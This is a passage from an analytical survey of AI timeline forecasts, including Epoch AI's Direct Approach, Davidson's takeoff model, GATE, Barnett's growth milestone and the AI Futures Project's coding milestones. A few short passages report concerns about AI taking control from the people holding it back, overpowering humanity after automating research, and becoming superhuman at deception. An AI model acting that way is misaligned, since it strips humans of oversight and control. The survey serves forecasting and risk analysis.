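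Epoch AI wanted to forecast TAI, though, and a ceiling makes a poor central estimate. Its researchers thought the ceiling was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, provided that current kinds of models remain the main approach. So they moved the whole distribution toward 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time, by multiplying every logarithmic distance from that point by 5/7. A requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰, and a requirement of 10³⁹ becomes 10³⁵. The worked example falls from 6 × 10³⁴ to about 10³².

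This step lowers the central requirement by a factor of about 600. Epoch AI gives no derivation for 5/7, which is a judgement about how much easier TAI is than perfect imitation. The argument that the forecast dates TAI rather than perfect imitation therefore rests mostly on this rounded fraction.

Another adjustment raised the compute requirement. The original distribution gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used, which would have meant that TAI had already arrived. Barnett and Besiroglu considered deleting everything below 10²⁵ FLOP, but if a run of that size has not transformed the world, there is also reason to doubt that slightly larger runs will. They instead used a statistical model in which TAI becomes more likely as runs get larger, and updated it on the years that had passed without TAI. This update relies on the absence of a new industrial revolution,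 although the condition for arrival is about text. The forecast would therefore count a model that met the text condition without changing the economy as a failure to meet it.

Epoch AI's median of 2029 and its 80% range of 2025 to 2084 include both adjustments. TAI did not arrive by the end of 2025. This is weak evidence against the forecast, which put the chance of TAI by then at 10%. The forecast also includes a 9% chance that TAI arrives after 2100 or never.

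Getting from the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the largest run in 2023 to 10³² by 2029 requires effective compute to grow by about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's default has spending on the largest run growing roughly threefold a year, which adds nearly half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms add up to 0.4 more if language models improve as fast as computer vision did, and cheaper and more specialised chips have to make up most of the rest. Simulations with lower compute requirements reach them sooner, which also helps make the median date earlier.

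Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, used the same theory but reached a very different conclusion. Assuming a slowdown of 10 and a paper of 4,000 words, Liu found that the model would need two billion times GPT-4's compute, or about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP. This is very close to Epoch AI's unadjusted figure because the effects of a shorter text and a sharper judge cancel out. At GPT-4's cost per FLOP, Liu put the price at 2 × 10¹⁶ dollars, or 200 years of world output. Even if half of world output went to the project every year, it wouldn't finish until 2133.

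Liu inferred that the first AI with general human abilities will not be a scaled-up GPT. The two forecasts differ by a century mostly because of their assumptions about price. Liu held algorithms and hardware at their 2023 level, while Epoch AI let both improve and then also took off the factor of 600. Quoting 2029 as the year of indistinguishable papers also slightly misreads the forecast, because after the 5/7 adjustment the model no longer requires text that good.

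### A conditional forecast of an upper bound

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster whom Epoch AI asked for comments, called the approach elegant and recommended publishing the report in his *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). But he thought the report should have stated more prominently that its result was a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed to reach TAI. Epoch had said at the start that indistinguishability is sufficient but not necessary, which a reader who skips ahead to the chart of dates could easily miss.

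"Conditional" refers to several assumptions. Sempere thought most of the uncertainty would come from whether scaling laws continue to hold. He pointed out that the law has four adjustable constants plus the floor *E*, which gives it a lot of freedom to fit past data.

The size of the extrapolation makes this worry fairly serious. DeepMind's experiments covered models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Epoch AI researchers. The model in the worked example has over 200,000 times as many parameters as the largest of those and trains on more than four million times as much text.

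Epoch AI includes uncertainty about the constants by giving α and β a standard deviation of 0.05 each, which looks small. If both are one standard deviation higher than their central values, the unadjusted requirement falls to about 10³⁰ FLOP. If both are one standard deviation lower, it rises to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI's replication shows that this concern applies in practice. Its researchers recovered the data from DeepMind's charts, refitted the law and got noticeably different constants: *A* = 482.0, *B* = 2085.4, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The research group Convergence Analysis, which published a walkthrough of the Direct Approach in 2024, reports that DeepMind's own constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about 20.

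In the worked example, the new constants cut the compute requirement from 6 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³² FLOP. Convergence Analysis put the new constants into an Epoch AI notebook, which works somewhat differently from the published model, and also got earlier dates.

The refit also raised the floor *E* from 1.693 to 1.817 nats per token, a change about 28 times the 0.00444 gap that the model is supposed to reach. The calculation doesn't use *E*, because the gap is measured from it, but *E* matters to the interpretation. If a particular kind of model and training method levels off somewhat above the true entropy of human text, no amount of compute will bring its real gap down to 0.00444.

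The table shows how the requirement responds when one input changes and the others stay at their central values.

| Input changed | Requirement before the 5/7 adjustment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 10³² FLOP |
| k-performance of 2,000 tokens (low end of the 80% range) | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| k-performance of 5,600 tokens (one average paper) | 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| k-performance of 222,000 tokens (high end) | 2 × 10⁴¹ | 5 × 10³⁶ |
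| Slowdown of 9.84 (15th percentile) | 3 × 10³⁹ | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| Slowdown of 290 (85th percentile) | 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| Epoch AI's refitted scaling law | 3 × 10³² | 2 × 10³⁰ |

Convergence Analysis tried other values for k-performance and slowdown in the interactive version. Changes that its researchers found reasonable moved the median a few decades later. Changes in the other direction moved it only slightly earlier, and the earliest median they could produce was 2025, because the model already accounts for TAI not having arrived. The published median of 2029 is therefore close to the earliest the model can produce.

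Barnett and Besiroglu called the estimate highly speculative, and Epoch AI's values for k-performance and the slowdown both came from an internal poll. Epoch AI doesn't treat 2029 as settled in its other writing either. Its *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* forecasts that the automation of labour will set off a productivity explosion "later this century".

Another limitation of the scaling law is that DeepMind fitted it to text from the internet, while the endpoint concerns scientific papers. More internet text wouldn't fix this. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) confirms that standard scaling laws apply only to the kind of text they describe, and Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that theirs applies only to the model and dataset DeepMind used. Web text and papers may differ in how fast the gap closes and in how much each remaining nat matters. A model could keep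 lowering its average loss by getting better at predicting forum posts, without getting any better at science.

Predicting the loss as an intermediate step may be a mistake. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, compared two ways to predict a model's benchmark scores. Predicting the score directly from the training budget extrapolated better than predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss, because errors in the two steps compounded. They didn't study whether people can recognise a model's text. But the Direct Approach also predicts loss from compute and then ability from loss, and its second step has been tested much less than theirs.

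### Who the judge is

Sempere found the slowdown factor irritating because a judge who knew she was underreacting to evidence by a factor of 50 could just react more strongly. He suspected that human judges also have an error rate, sometimes taking evidence that points toward the human as pointing toward the machine, or the reverse.

He also questioned the assumption that judges stop almost exactly at their threshold. Some models might write nearly perfect text with an occasional glaring mistake, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures, and seeing one would take a judge straight from unsure to certain. He also wondered whether texts that contain new scientific discoveries are ergodic. He didn't expect most of these approximations to introduce much error, but he was least sure about ergodicity because he hadn't thought about it much.

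The slowdown affects what reaching the endpoint means, as well as the arithmetic. In the worked example, an ideal judge identifies the model after 21,000 ÷ 53.1, or about 400 tokens, which is less than a page. The model's papers pass only because human readers miss almost all the evidence. If they miss only an odd preference for certain adverbs, this is harmless, and the model may be an excellent scientist. If they also miss small errors of reasoning that show up only when someone tries to build on the result, the model is worse than the scientists it imitates, and the claim that "indistinguishability implies competence" fails.

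Barnett and Besiroglu say that the judge can be as strong as one likes, with tools and unlimited time. A stronger judge makes it safer to infer expert ability from indistinguishable text. But a judge with tools has a smaller slowdown, which raises the compute requirement, and at the 15th-percentile slowdown the requirement is already about 50,000 times the central estimate. It's hard to see how a forecaster could combine such a strong judge with the low compute requirement.

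Judging from the text alone has a further problem with scientific papers, because someone who only reads a paper can't tell whether anyone ran the experiment it reports. A model could write up an invented result that no reader could distinguish from a real one, without advancing science. The argument works better for software, where a judge can run the code. Software is also closer to Barnett and Besiroglu's own example of a model that generates complete programs that compile and work.

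The Direct Approach gives an upper bound on the compute needed to produce text like an expert's. This is also an upper bound for TAI only if producing such text is enough to do science, and doing science by computer is enough to transform the economy.

In an appendix, Barnett and Besiroglu describe a way to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would see a text one word at a time, stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it, and earn rewards for being quick and well calibrated. The experimenters would compare the volunteers' speed with the ideal judge's, which can be calculated from the gap.

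Liu made a rough estimate of the slowdown from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after seeing perhaps 30 to 50 tokens. Liu calculated that they had gathered 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token, compared with 0.14 for an ideal judge of GPT-4, and concluded that the slowdown was between 5 and 14.

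The estimate is crude because GPT-4 was only one of several models in the game. It is still well below Epoch AI's median of 53.1. The players were ordinary people, and trained experts would presumably be faster, which would raise the requirement further.

### Five-minute chats and four papers' worth of text

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run the best-known recent tests of whether people can recognise a language model. In both, a judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, and correctly identified real people in 66%. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the figures were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

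The test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) was harder for the machine because each judge talked to a person and a model side by side, for up to five minutes, and then picked the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games played by two groups, undergraduates and paid online participants. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 got 56% with the same instructions. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, so the judges weren't guessing at random.

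The Direct Approach would have predicted this result, which looks like its condition coming true, at least for short texts. By the formula above, a model trained with GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a gap of about 0.13. A judge needs about 700 tokens to recognise the model with Epoch AI's median slowdown, and about 135 with a slowdown of 10. The median game in the 2025 test had eight messages. If those were about as long as the messages Liu counted in *Human or Not?*, the judge saw a few dozen tokens from the model. Even much longer messages would have given her too little text to be sure with either slowdown.

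A pass at this length therefore doesn't establish which slowdown is right, although the choice between 10 and 53.1 changes the compute for manuscript-length text by a factor of nearly 50,000. It also doesn't show at what length GPT-4.5 would have failed, because the time limit ended the game first. The chats test only the very beginning of the scaling law's curve. Under that law, going from their 700 tokens to a manuscript's 21,000 takes about three billion times as much compute.

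The judges also rarely asked about anything a scientist would need to know. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they mostly cited writing style and conversational flow. Small talk reveals a lot about whether someone sounds like a student, but very little about whether they can carry an argument through thirty paragraphs without contradicting themselves. Epoch AI chose a long text to test that ability. Experience might also help a judge. In the 2023 study, people who knew more about language models and had played more games were better at spotting the models, though Jones and Bergen found no such effect that held across both groups in 2025.

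Two of the 2025 results cast doubt on the theory itself. When GPT-4.5 wasn't instructed to play a character, judges picked it as the human only 36% of the time. The underlying model, its training compute and presumably its loss were the same in both conditions, so how easily people recognise a model depends heavily on its instructions, which the scaling law leaves out. Developers also train chat models further to be helpful, which may make their writing less like the human text they first learned to predict.

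The other result is the 73% itself, which is too high for any value of the slowdown factor to reproduce. Under the slowdown model, a judge moves in the right direction on average, only more slowly than the ideal judge. At worst she guesses, so a perfect imitator would score 50%. Judges who choose the machine almost three times out of four are reacting to a real difference between the two partners and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Anyone who reversed their verdicts would be right 73% of the time. Sempere had suggested in 2023 that judges make this sort of mistake.

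These chats are decent evidence that models can replace a human in casual conversation, with the social consequences that Jones and Bergen worry about, such as deception and the loss of jobs that consist of talking to people. A test of Epoch AI's endpoint would have to give working scientists several complete papers in their own field and time to check the references and repeat the analysis, and slang and a shy manner would not help a model pass it.

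## Davidson's takeoff model, GATE and the automation of all cognitive tasks

The Direct Approach treats expert-like text as evidence that AI could do an expert's work. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy instead forecasts the automation of work directly. It treats the economy as a large collection of tasks and estimates when AI could do all the cognitive ones. Davidson mainly wanted to know how quickly AI would go from being able to do a fifth of this work to being able to do all of it, so he had to date both points.

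### Full automation, defined task by task

Davidson defines AGI as "AI that could readily perform ~100% of cognitive tasks" as well as a human professional. This could be one general system or many narrow ones working together, and he thinks his model suits the narrow systems better. Cotra's forecast required a single model.

Davidson uses "readily" to mean that firms could profitably adopt the AI within a year. If a model could draft contracts but every law firm needed three years of custom engineering before it could rely on the drafts, Davidson wouldn't count contract drafting. He would count it if each firm could profitably set the model up in six months, even if no firm had done so.

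Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. World output was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to workers, so automating 20% of tasks corresponds to about $10 trillion a year, and automating 1% to about half a trillion. When he wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he concluded that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

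Fixing the weights at their 2020 values keeps the percentage from falling as AI automates more work. Automated tasks usually get cheaper and make up a smaller share of the economy, so weights based on current prices could shrink the measured percentage. But jobs invented after 2020 have no weight, so AI could reach 100% on Davidson's scale while people still did work that nobody paid for in 2020. Davidson lists this among the weaknesses of the measure, along with the difficulty of finding out what percentage AI can do at any given time.

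Davidson's date also requires enough computing power to replace every worker, but in his simulations this usually comes less than one year after the first AI able to do all the tasks. His best guess is that AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms and that each copy runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. If the training run lasts four months, or about 10⁷ seconds, the computers used for it can do 10²⁹ FLOP per second, enough to run ten trillion copies.

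### Why there is a starting point at 20%

Davidson considered measuring takeoff, the period of transition, by economic growth, for example from 5% a year to 30%. He decided against it because AI could improve explosively while bottlenecks held output back. He instead started takeoff at the point where AI can automate enough cognitive tasks to matter a great deal. He set this at 20% of tasks, a figure he calls fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, since a single success such as automated driving might reach it, and 50% too high, since AI might already have transformed the economy by then.

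The starting point also affects the date of full automation. Davidson calls the extra compute needed to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100% the "effective FLOP gap", and his best guess is four orders of magnitude. He estimates that AI trained with 10³² FLOP could do 20% of tasks and AI trained with 10³⁶ FLOP could do all of them.

The evidence for this gap is weak. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Differences in brain size and IQ among people suggest a gap of two orders of magnitude or less. If quick feedback is enough to train AI for the first 20% of tasks but some of the rest need feedback over months, the gap would be more than five. He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude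 plausible.

If two forecasters agree that AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the one who assumes a wider gap expects a slower takeoff but an earlier AGI, because she expects useful AI to arrive sooner, speed up research on chips and algorithms, and attract more investment. Matthew Barnett, co-author of the Direct Approach, tested how much this matters in an essay for Epoch AI. Davidson's default settings gave full automation around 2040, and switching off the effects of partial automation moved the date to 2053.

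Davidson himself estimates a smaller speed-up, about six years relative to Cotra's method. With either estimate, people who agree on the endpoint and the compute it needs can still give very different dates because they disagree about what weaker AI will do before that endpoint is reached.

### How much the percentage matters

An invented example shows how the date depends on the percentage chosen as the target. AI reaches 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2035. Full automation takes four more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and the share of tasks rises by 20 percentage points with each one. Effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the average Davidson found for this stretch with human investment alone.

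In the middle column of the table, growth stays at that rate. In the right-hand column, AI speeds up its own development. If it has automated a share *a* of tasks, progress is 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) times as fast, which means twice as fast at 50% and five times as fast at 80%. Davidson uses this rule in a toy model to check his simulation. Under this rule, the time left until full automation is 5 × (1 − *a*)² years.

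| Target | Steady growth | AI speeds up progress |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of tasks | January 2035 | January 2035 |
| 50% | January 2038 | December 2036 |
| 80% | January 2041 | January 2038 |
| 95% | July 2042 | March 2038 |
| 100% | January 2043 | March 2038 |
| 100%, if the last 5% need 100 times more compute than the even rise implies | January 2047 | May 2038 |

With steady growth, choosing 50% automation rather than 100% moves the forecast by five years, and having a last 5% of tasks that are hard to automate adds four years. With the feedback, these effects shrink to 15 months and two or three months, respectively.

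In the right-hand column, AI speeds up progress twentyfold at the end of the process. This is too optimistic, because researchers need chips to run experiments and factories to make the chips. Davidson's full model allows for this by including some tasks that neither people nor AI can do, only equipment or, in software research, computing power. If such bottlenecks limited the speed-up to a factor of two, the last 5% would add two years.

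The last few per cent also matter a great deal to the economy. According to Davidson's formula, if AI automates a share *x* of tasks, output rises by a factor between 1 ÷ (1 − *x*) and 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)³, depending on how many copies of the AI are running. The factor is 2 to 8 at 50% automation and 20 to 8,000 at 95%. Until automation reaches 100%, the people doing the remaining tasks limit output, however many copies there are. The formula leaves out physical capital, so the larger numbers aren't forecasts. Davidson's "wild guess" is that automating every cognitive task with unlimited AI, but no additional machines or buildings, would raise GDP about sixfold.

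### What AI could do and what it does

Davidson's 100% automation refers to what AI could do, but his model also simulates economic output. He thinks its growth figures are too high because it leaves out delays in adoption. In the median simulation, the world economy is doubling every 21 years ten years before full automation, every 8.4 years five years before and every 2.4 years two years before.

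Taken literally, Davidson's model therefore reaches Cotra's threshold for TAI, the world economy doubling every two and a half years, about two years before AI could do all cognitive work. With realistic delays in adoption, growth could reach that threshold years after AI gains that ability.

Davidson expects the delays to be uneven. Firms that design chips or do AI research should adopt AI quickly, because they face fewer regulations and don't have to win over nervous customers. Hospitals and courts would presumably be slower. Very capable AI might also remove the obstacles to its own use, either by making adoption easier or by taking control from the people holding it back. Davidson therefore thinks that much of AI's impact could come suddenly, after it is already superhuman. He says that AI that could kill everyone if it wanted to may arrive before AI *actually* adds $10 trillion a year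 to output.

Economic output would then be a poor warning sign, because the dangerous ability could arrive first. Davidson's 20% threshold doesn't fully solve this problem, since it is hard for outsiders to tell what AI *could* automate within a year if firms tried.

### GATE and all economically relevant work

Epoch AI's GATE model extends the endpoint from cognitive tasks to labour in general. Full automation means that AI has reached parity with people and can do all economically relevant tasks. *GATE* calls the effective compute at which this happens *T* and calculates the share of tasks that AI can do from the size of the largest training run, with an allowance for letting a model think for longer. Between a starting level *C*₀ and *T*,

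share = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (log *C* − log *C*₀) ÷ (log *T* − log *C*₀)

*C* is effective compute, *f*₀ is the share of tasks that AI already does, and the distance from *C*₀ to *T* is Davidson's FLOP gap. Epoch AI's staff chose the *f*₀ that makes the model's spending on compute, as a share of GDP, match the real share.

For example, if *f*₀ is 10%, *T* is 10³³ FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI can do 10% of tasks at 10²⁹ FLOP, 55% at 10³¹ and 90% at 3.6 × 10³². Going from 90% to 100% takes less than a threefold increase in compute, because the formula assumes that every 10 percentage points after *f*₀ require the same proportional increase. The standard function has no long tail of much harder tasks, so a user who expects one can raise *T* or supply a different function.

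GATE includes physical work but doesn't distinguish it from cognitive work. Tasks differ only in complexity, which determines how much compute it takes to automate them, so bricklaying and accounting are on the same scale. Epoch AI's staff acknowledge that leaving out the distinction could matter a lot, since AI has made slower progress in the physical world and robots probably need a different model of production. They left it out because they had no good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or of how robotics would scale.

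This makes GATE's endpoint look broader than it is. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE sets its compute requirement by comparison with the brain, as Cotra's report does. It adds nothing for building robots, collecting the data to train them or manufacturing enough of them. The date is best read as a date for automating cognitive work, plus an assumption that physical work becomes automatable at the same time.

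GATE's outputs include the size of the largest training run, the share of tasks automated, world output, consumption and investment, so a user can get several dates from one simulation. The share of tasks automated reaches 100% when the largest model is capable enough. The effect on output depends on the number of "digital workers" for each task, which GATE calculates by dividing the compute assigned to the task by the compute each worker needs. If a task gets 10²⁰ FLOP per second and a worker needs 10¹⁵, AI supplies 100,000 workers.

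The AI Futures Project describes GATE's 2034 as a date for AGI. This most naturally means the year AI becomes able to do 100% of tasks, so the date, like Davidson's, is about ability. GATE's simulated economy can use that ability with very little friction. A benevolent planner, who by default knows in advance how much compute automation will take, divides output between consumption and investment to maximise people's welfare over time. Displaced workers move immediately to the remaining tasks. Expanding the stock of chips or machinery quickly is expensive, but there are no competing companies, regulators or reluctant customers.

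GATE has optional settings that make its planner less perfect. One makes the planner undervalue research, as a private company would if competitors could copy its discoveries. Another makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall before it reaches 100%, which tends to reduce investment. Even with this setting, automation in the model always reaches 100%, because Epoch AI was mainly interested in the transition to AGI. GATE can therefore estimate when full automation happens, given its assumptions, but not whether it happens.

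GATE holds all technological progress outside AI constant, so discoveries made by AI, such as a better battery or a new drug, don't raise productivity in the model. Its growth figures could therefore be too low, even though its planner is unrealistically efficient.

### The dates and how they moved

| Model and settings | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson, default settings in 2023 | about 2040 |
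| Davidson, best guess of 10³⁶ FLOP, without trading training for thinking time | 2044 |
| Davidson, median of simulations with requirements based on Cotra's | 2043 |
| Davidson, median of simulations with a typical requirement of 10³¹ FLOP | late 2033 |
| Davidson's model with newer data, according to the AI Futures Project | late 2020s or early 2030s |
| GATE, median parameters | 2034 |

The simulations behind the 2043 median gave a 10% chance of full automation by 2029 and a 20% chance that it would come after 2070. Davidson set the requirements for these simulations by adding one order of magnitude to Cotra's distribution, because he thought full automation was a higher bar than TAI.

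The difference between 2040 and 2044 probably comes from thinking time. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 answers to a maths problem and choosing the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. If developers can run trillions of copies, they may get the output of AGI from a weaker model that thinks for longer. He thought this could cut the size of the necessary training run by one to three orders of magnitude.

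The forecast later moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s, but its endpoint stayed the same. The AI Futures Project kept Davidson's model and put in newer data on compute and algorithms. Davidson's estimate for algorithms was more likely to be far off than his estimate for compute. Most measurements in specific fields showed algorithmic efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming two and a half years for AGI. He said a more aggressive assumption would make his dates two to five years earlier.

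If efficiency has instead tripled every year, Davidson's model gets the same head start as Cotra's, about 1.8 orders of magnitude by 2025. At half an order of magnitude a year, that equals more than three years of progress, and the faster rate also shortens the time remaining. Together, these effects can explain a revision of roughly a decade without a change of target. As with Cotra's forecast, though, the efficiency gains measured on today's AI would have to carry over to the target.

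GATE's date of 2034 is at most a few years later than Davidson's updated range, although GATE nominally includes physical work. GATE's compute requirement doesn't reflect how hard physical work is to automate, so the closeness of the dates isn't evidence that automating it will be easy.

### Growth as the milestone

Barnett argues in his Epoch AI essay that forecasters should judge AI by how widely it automates work and how that affects economic growth. He finds the usual idea of AGI too vague, because it doesn't specify whether the system has to match the median person or the best. He also sees no obvious reason to care about one system with certain properties, since a set of narrow programs could change the world first. He expects the money to be made from automating labour to drive AI development, so the effect on the economy seems to him the natural thing for forecasts to date.

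His definition is much easier to check than Davidson's. The year of TAI is the first year after 2022 in which any of these things happens:

- world output exceeds 130% of its previous peak
- world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous peak
- fewer than one billion people remain alive.

The energy condition covers a transformation that GDP statistics miss, and the population condition covers a catastrophe that happens before any boom.

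Barnett thinks such growth is plausible because AI workers, unlike people, can multiply as fast as factories make chips. In a simple calculation, he assumes software that is as useful as a human brain when it uses the same amount of computation, which he takes to be 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At the 2023 price of compute, investing about 45% of output in new hardware would then make the economy grow by more than 30% a year, even without new inventions.

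Writing in May 2023, he concluded from the same reasoning that growth couldn't arrive within four years. He estimated that the world had less than $75 billion worth of AI chips. At $30,000 and 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, their combined capacity would be about 10²² FLOP per second, enough for ten million AI workers, compared with a human labour force of about three billion. Building a chip factory takes around three years, and firms would need time to reorganise. Most of the world's labour also has a physical component, and he had not been impressed by general-purpose robots.

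Barnett's median for TAI was 2045, although his single most likely year was 2029. He gave an 18% chance before 2030 and 78% before 2100. He thought TAI would probably arrive within 15 years without substantial delays, so his 2045 median includes a good deal of extra time for regulation, other disruptions and the chance that his model is wrong. In discussion of the essay, he said that developers might well train something close to AGI within four years, but testing it, building the hardware to run it and getting firms to use it would take several more.

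His critics replied that AI research could be automated much earlier than the rest of the economy. Ten million AI workers would make little difference among three billion people, but they would vastly outnumber machine learning researchers, of whom there were probably fewer than 100,000. Once developers teach one model a skill, every copy has it. The work could happen inside a few companies, where public distrust and the lack of good robots would matter much less. The AI could then become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people in practically every field, while most of the economy still ran on human labour.

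The critics therefore think 30% growth is the wrong thing to wait for. If AI could overpower humanity soon after it automates research, the time to act is before then, when economic statistics might still look ordinary.

Barnett accepted that AI would speed up research, but he expected the acceleration to spread across the economy's research and development. He put the chance of a single system racing ahead of the rest of the world at less than 20%, mainly because progress seems to depend more on compute than on clever ideas. Many algorithms only prove useful at large scale, and finding good ones may take many expensive experiments. The ten million workers in his calculation would use every AI chip in the world, leaving none for those experiments. His critics can partly answer that better algorithms would let each copy run on fewer chips, freeing some for experiments.

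Another objection was that Barnett's dates were too early, because the first AGI might be expensive to run and much better at some tasks than others, so it could take years or even decades to raise growth to 30%. Barnett answered that the long tail of his distribution allowed for such delays, and that he expected running costs to be similar to human wages or lower.

Davidson's report gives some support to the critics. He thought there was about a 65% chance of a temporary "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on roughly the same chips. He expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year unless people deliberately slowed it down, although he accepted that expensive experiments or long training runs could delay it. If he is right, Barnett's milestone will probably come too late to serve as a warning, though it remains the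 better date for anyone planning for wages or tax revenue. Davidson's own endpoint would give more notice, but he points out that his model can't date some of what the critics fear most, such as AI becoming superhuman at deception.

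## AI 2027, the AI Futures Model and superhuman coding

Davidson's endpoint is the automation of every cognitive task in the economy. The AI Futures Project starts with a narrower milestone, automating the coding that a leading AI developer needs to build its next model. Its forecasters think this would speed up AI research, which would eventually lead to the automation of the rest of Davidson's tasks. They have published two models that forecast when this coding will be automated, one alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a replacement, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. The replacement has an easier first milestone, so the two headline dates are for different milestones.

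### Two ways to replace a programmer

The April 2025 model forecast when the Superhuman Coder (SC) would arrive. An SC is an AI that gets as much done on its own as a leading AI company's programmers would if there were 30 times as many of them, each as competent as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. For a company with 100 programmers, that means matching 3,000 programmers who get through as many hours of work in a day as 90,000 ordinary ones, all to the standard of the best of the 100.

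The Automated Coder (AC), the first milestone of the December model, only has to replace the company's current human coders. The AI Futures Project imagines the company using the AI in place of those coders, with up to 5% of its computing power to run it. If the company's work would then go as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI, the AI is an AC. In the example, an AC has to match 100 ordinary programmers.

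By 2026 the forecasters were describing AC in terms of a company's preferences. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) describes it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point without laying anyone off, because engineers working with AI may still get more done than AI alone. Outsiders therefore could not date AC by watching for layoffs, and would have to know which option the company would choose if it were forced to.

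An SC does 900 times as much work as an AC, before counting the difference in quality, but Lifland calls it only a "somewhat stronger" milestone. This makes sense if the hard part is getting AI to do every coding task at all. After that, doing more of them mostly requires running the AI more cheaply, and the forecasters expect running costs to fall quickly.

### From coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model has four more milestones after AC. Each is defined by what the AI could do if it arrived in today's world, so the bar doesn't rise as the economy adapts to AI.

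| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Qualifies as an AC, and chooses and interprets experiments as well as a company's human researchers would if each were as skilled as the top one. It may use 1% of the company's computing power for this. |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Is ahead of the company's top researcher by twice as much as that researcher is ahead of the median one. |
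| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once with half of the country's AI computing power. |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Could automate the same jobs, but is ahead of the best human by twice as much as the best human is ahead of the median professional. |

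For the SIAR, the forecasters measure the gaps in standard deviations. If *s* is the number of standard deviations above the median researcher, the condition is

*s*(SIAR) − *s*(top) = 2 × (*s*(top) − *s*(median))

An SIAR is three times as far above the median researcher as the top researcher is. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 740 reaches, the SIAR is nine above, which about one in 10¹⁹ would reach. No real group of people contains anyone at that level, so the forecasters suggest imagining researchers drawn from endless parallel Earths. The milestone is well defined inside the model, but nobody could check whether an AI had reached it by comparing the AI with people.

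TED-AI and ASI concern all cognitive work, but the model calculates them from progress in AI research, a translation the AI Futures Project calls very rough. The test for TED-AI counts only remote jobs and allows the AI to fail at 5% of them, so it is narrower than the usual description, which covers virtually all cognitive tasks. Unlike Davidson, the forecasters don't require enough computing power to replace everyone at once.

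### Why forecasters pick coding

In the AI Futures Model, AI research needs people who build experiments and people with "research taste", meaning good judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. An AC takes over the building, so the company can run its experiments sooner and its models improve faster. If the better models also acquire good taste, the company reaches SAR and no longer needs its human researchers.

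Barnett's critics wanted warning of this process, rather than of the economic growth that might follow. Coding is also easier to measure than most work, because researchers can time people on programming tasks and give the same tasks to an AI, whereas there is no comparable test for running a hospital.

But reaching AC doesn't make AI transformative. A company could automate all its coding while lawyers, accountants and scientists in other fields kept working as before, and the growth statistics that Cotra and Barnett care about needn't change. AI research might not speed up much either. In the model, once code is plentiful, the company has to wait for its experiments to finish, and further gains in coding matter less and less.

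In December 2025, Lifland thought there was a 30% chance that ASI would follow AC within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. That left a 40% chance that ASI would take longer or never come.

Much of this uncertainty is about whether research can keep accelerating once AI does all of it. The *AI 2027* model used a number *r* that measures how well AI research resists diminishing returns. With computing power fixed, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes *b* times as long as the one before, where

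*b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, *b* is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. The *AI 2027* model used values of *r* that give a *b* between 0.64 and 0.78. If *b* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 8.4 months and the third 5.9. An endless series of such doublings would fit into 40 months, but they stop when AI reaches whatever limit intelligence has. In the AI Futures Model's median case, *b* is about 1.2 if better research taste is the only thing driving progress. If the first doubling takes a year, the second then takes 14.4 months and the third 17.3, so progress slows unless the company gets more chips.

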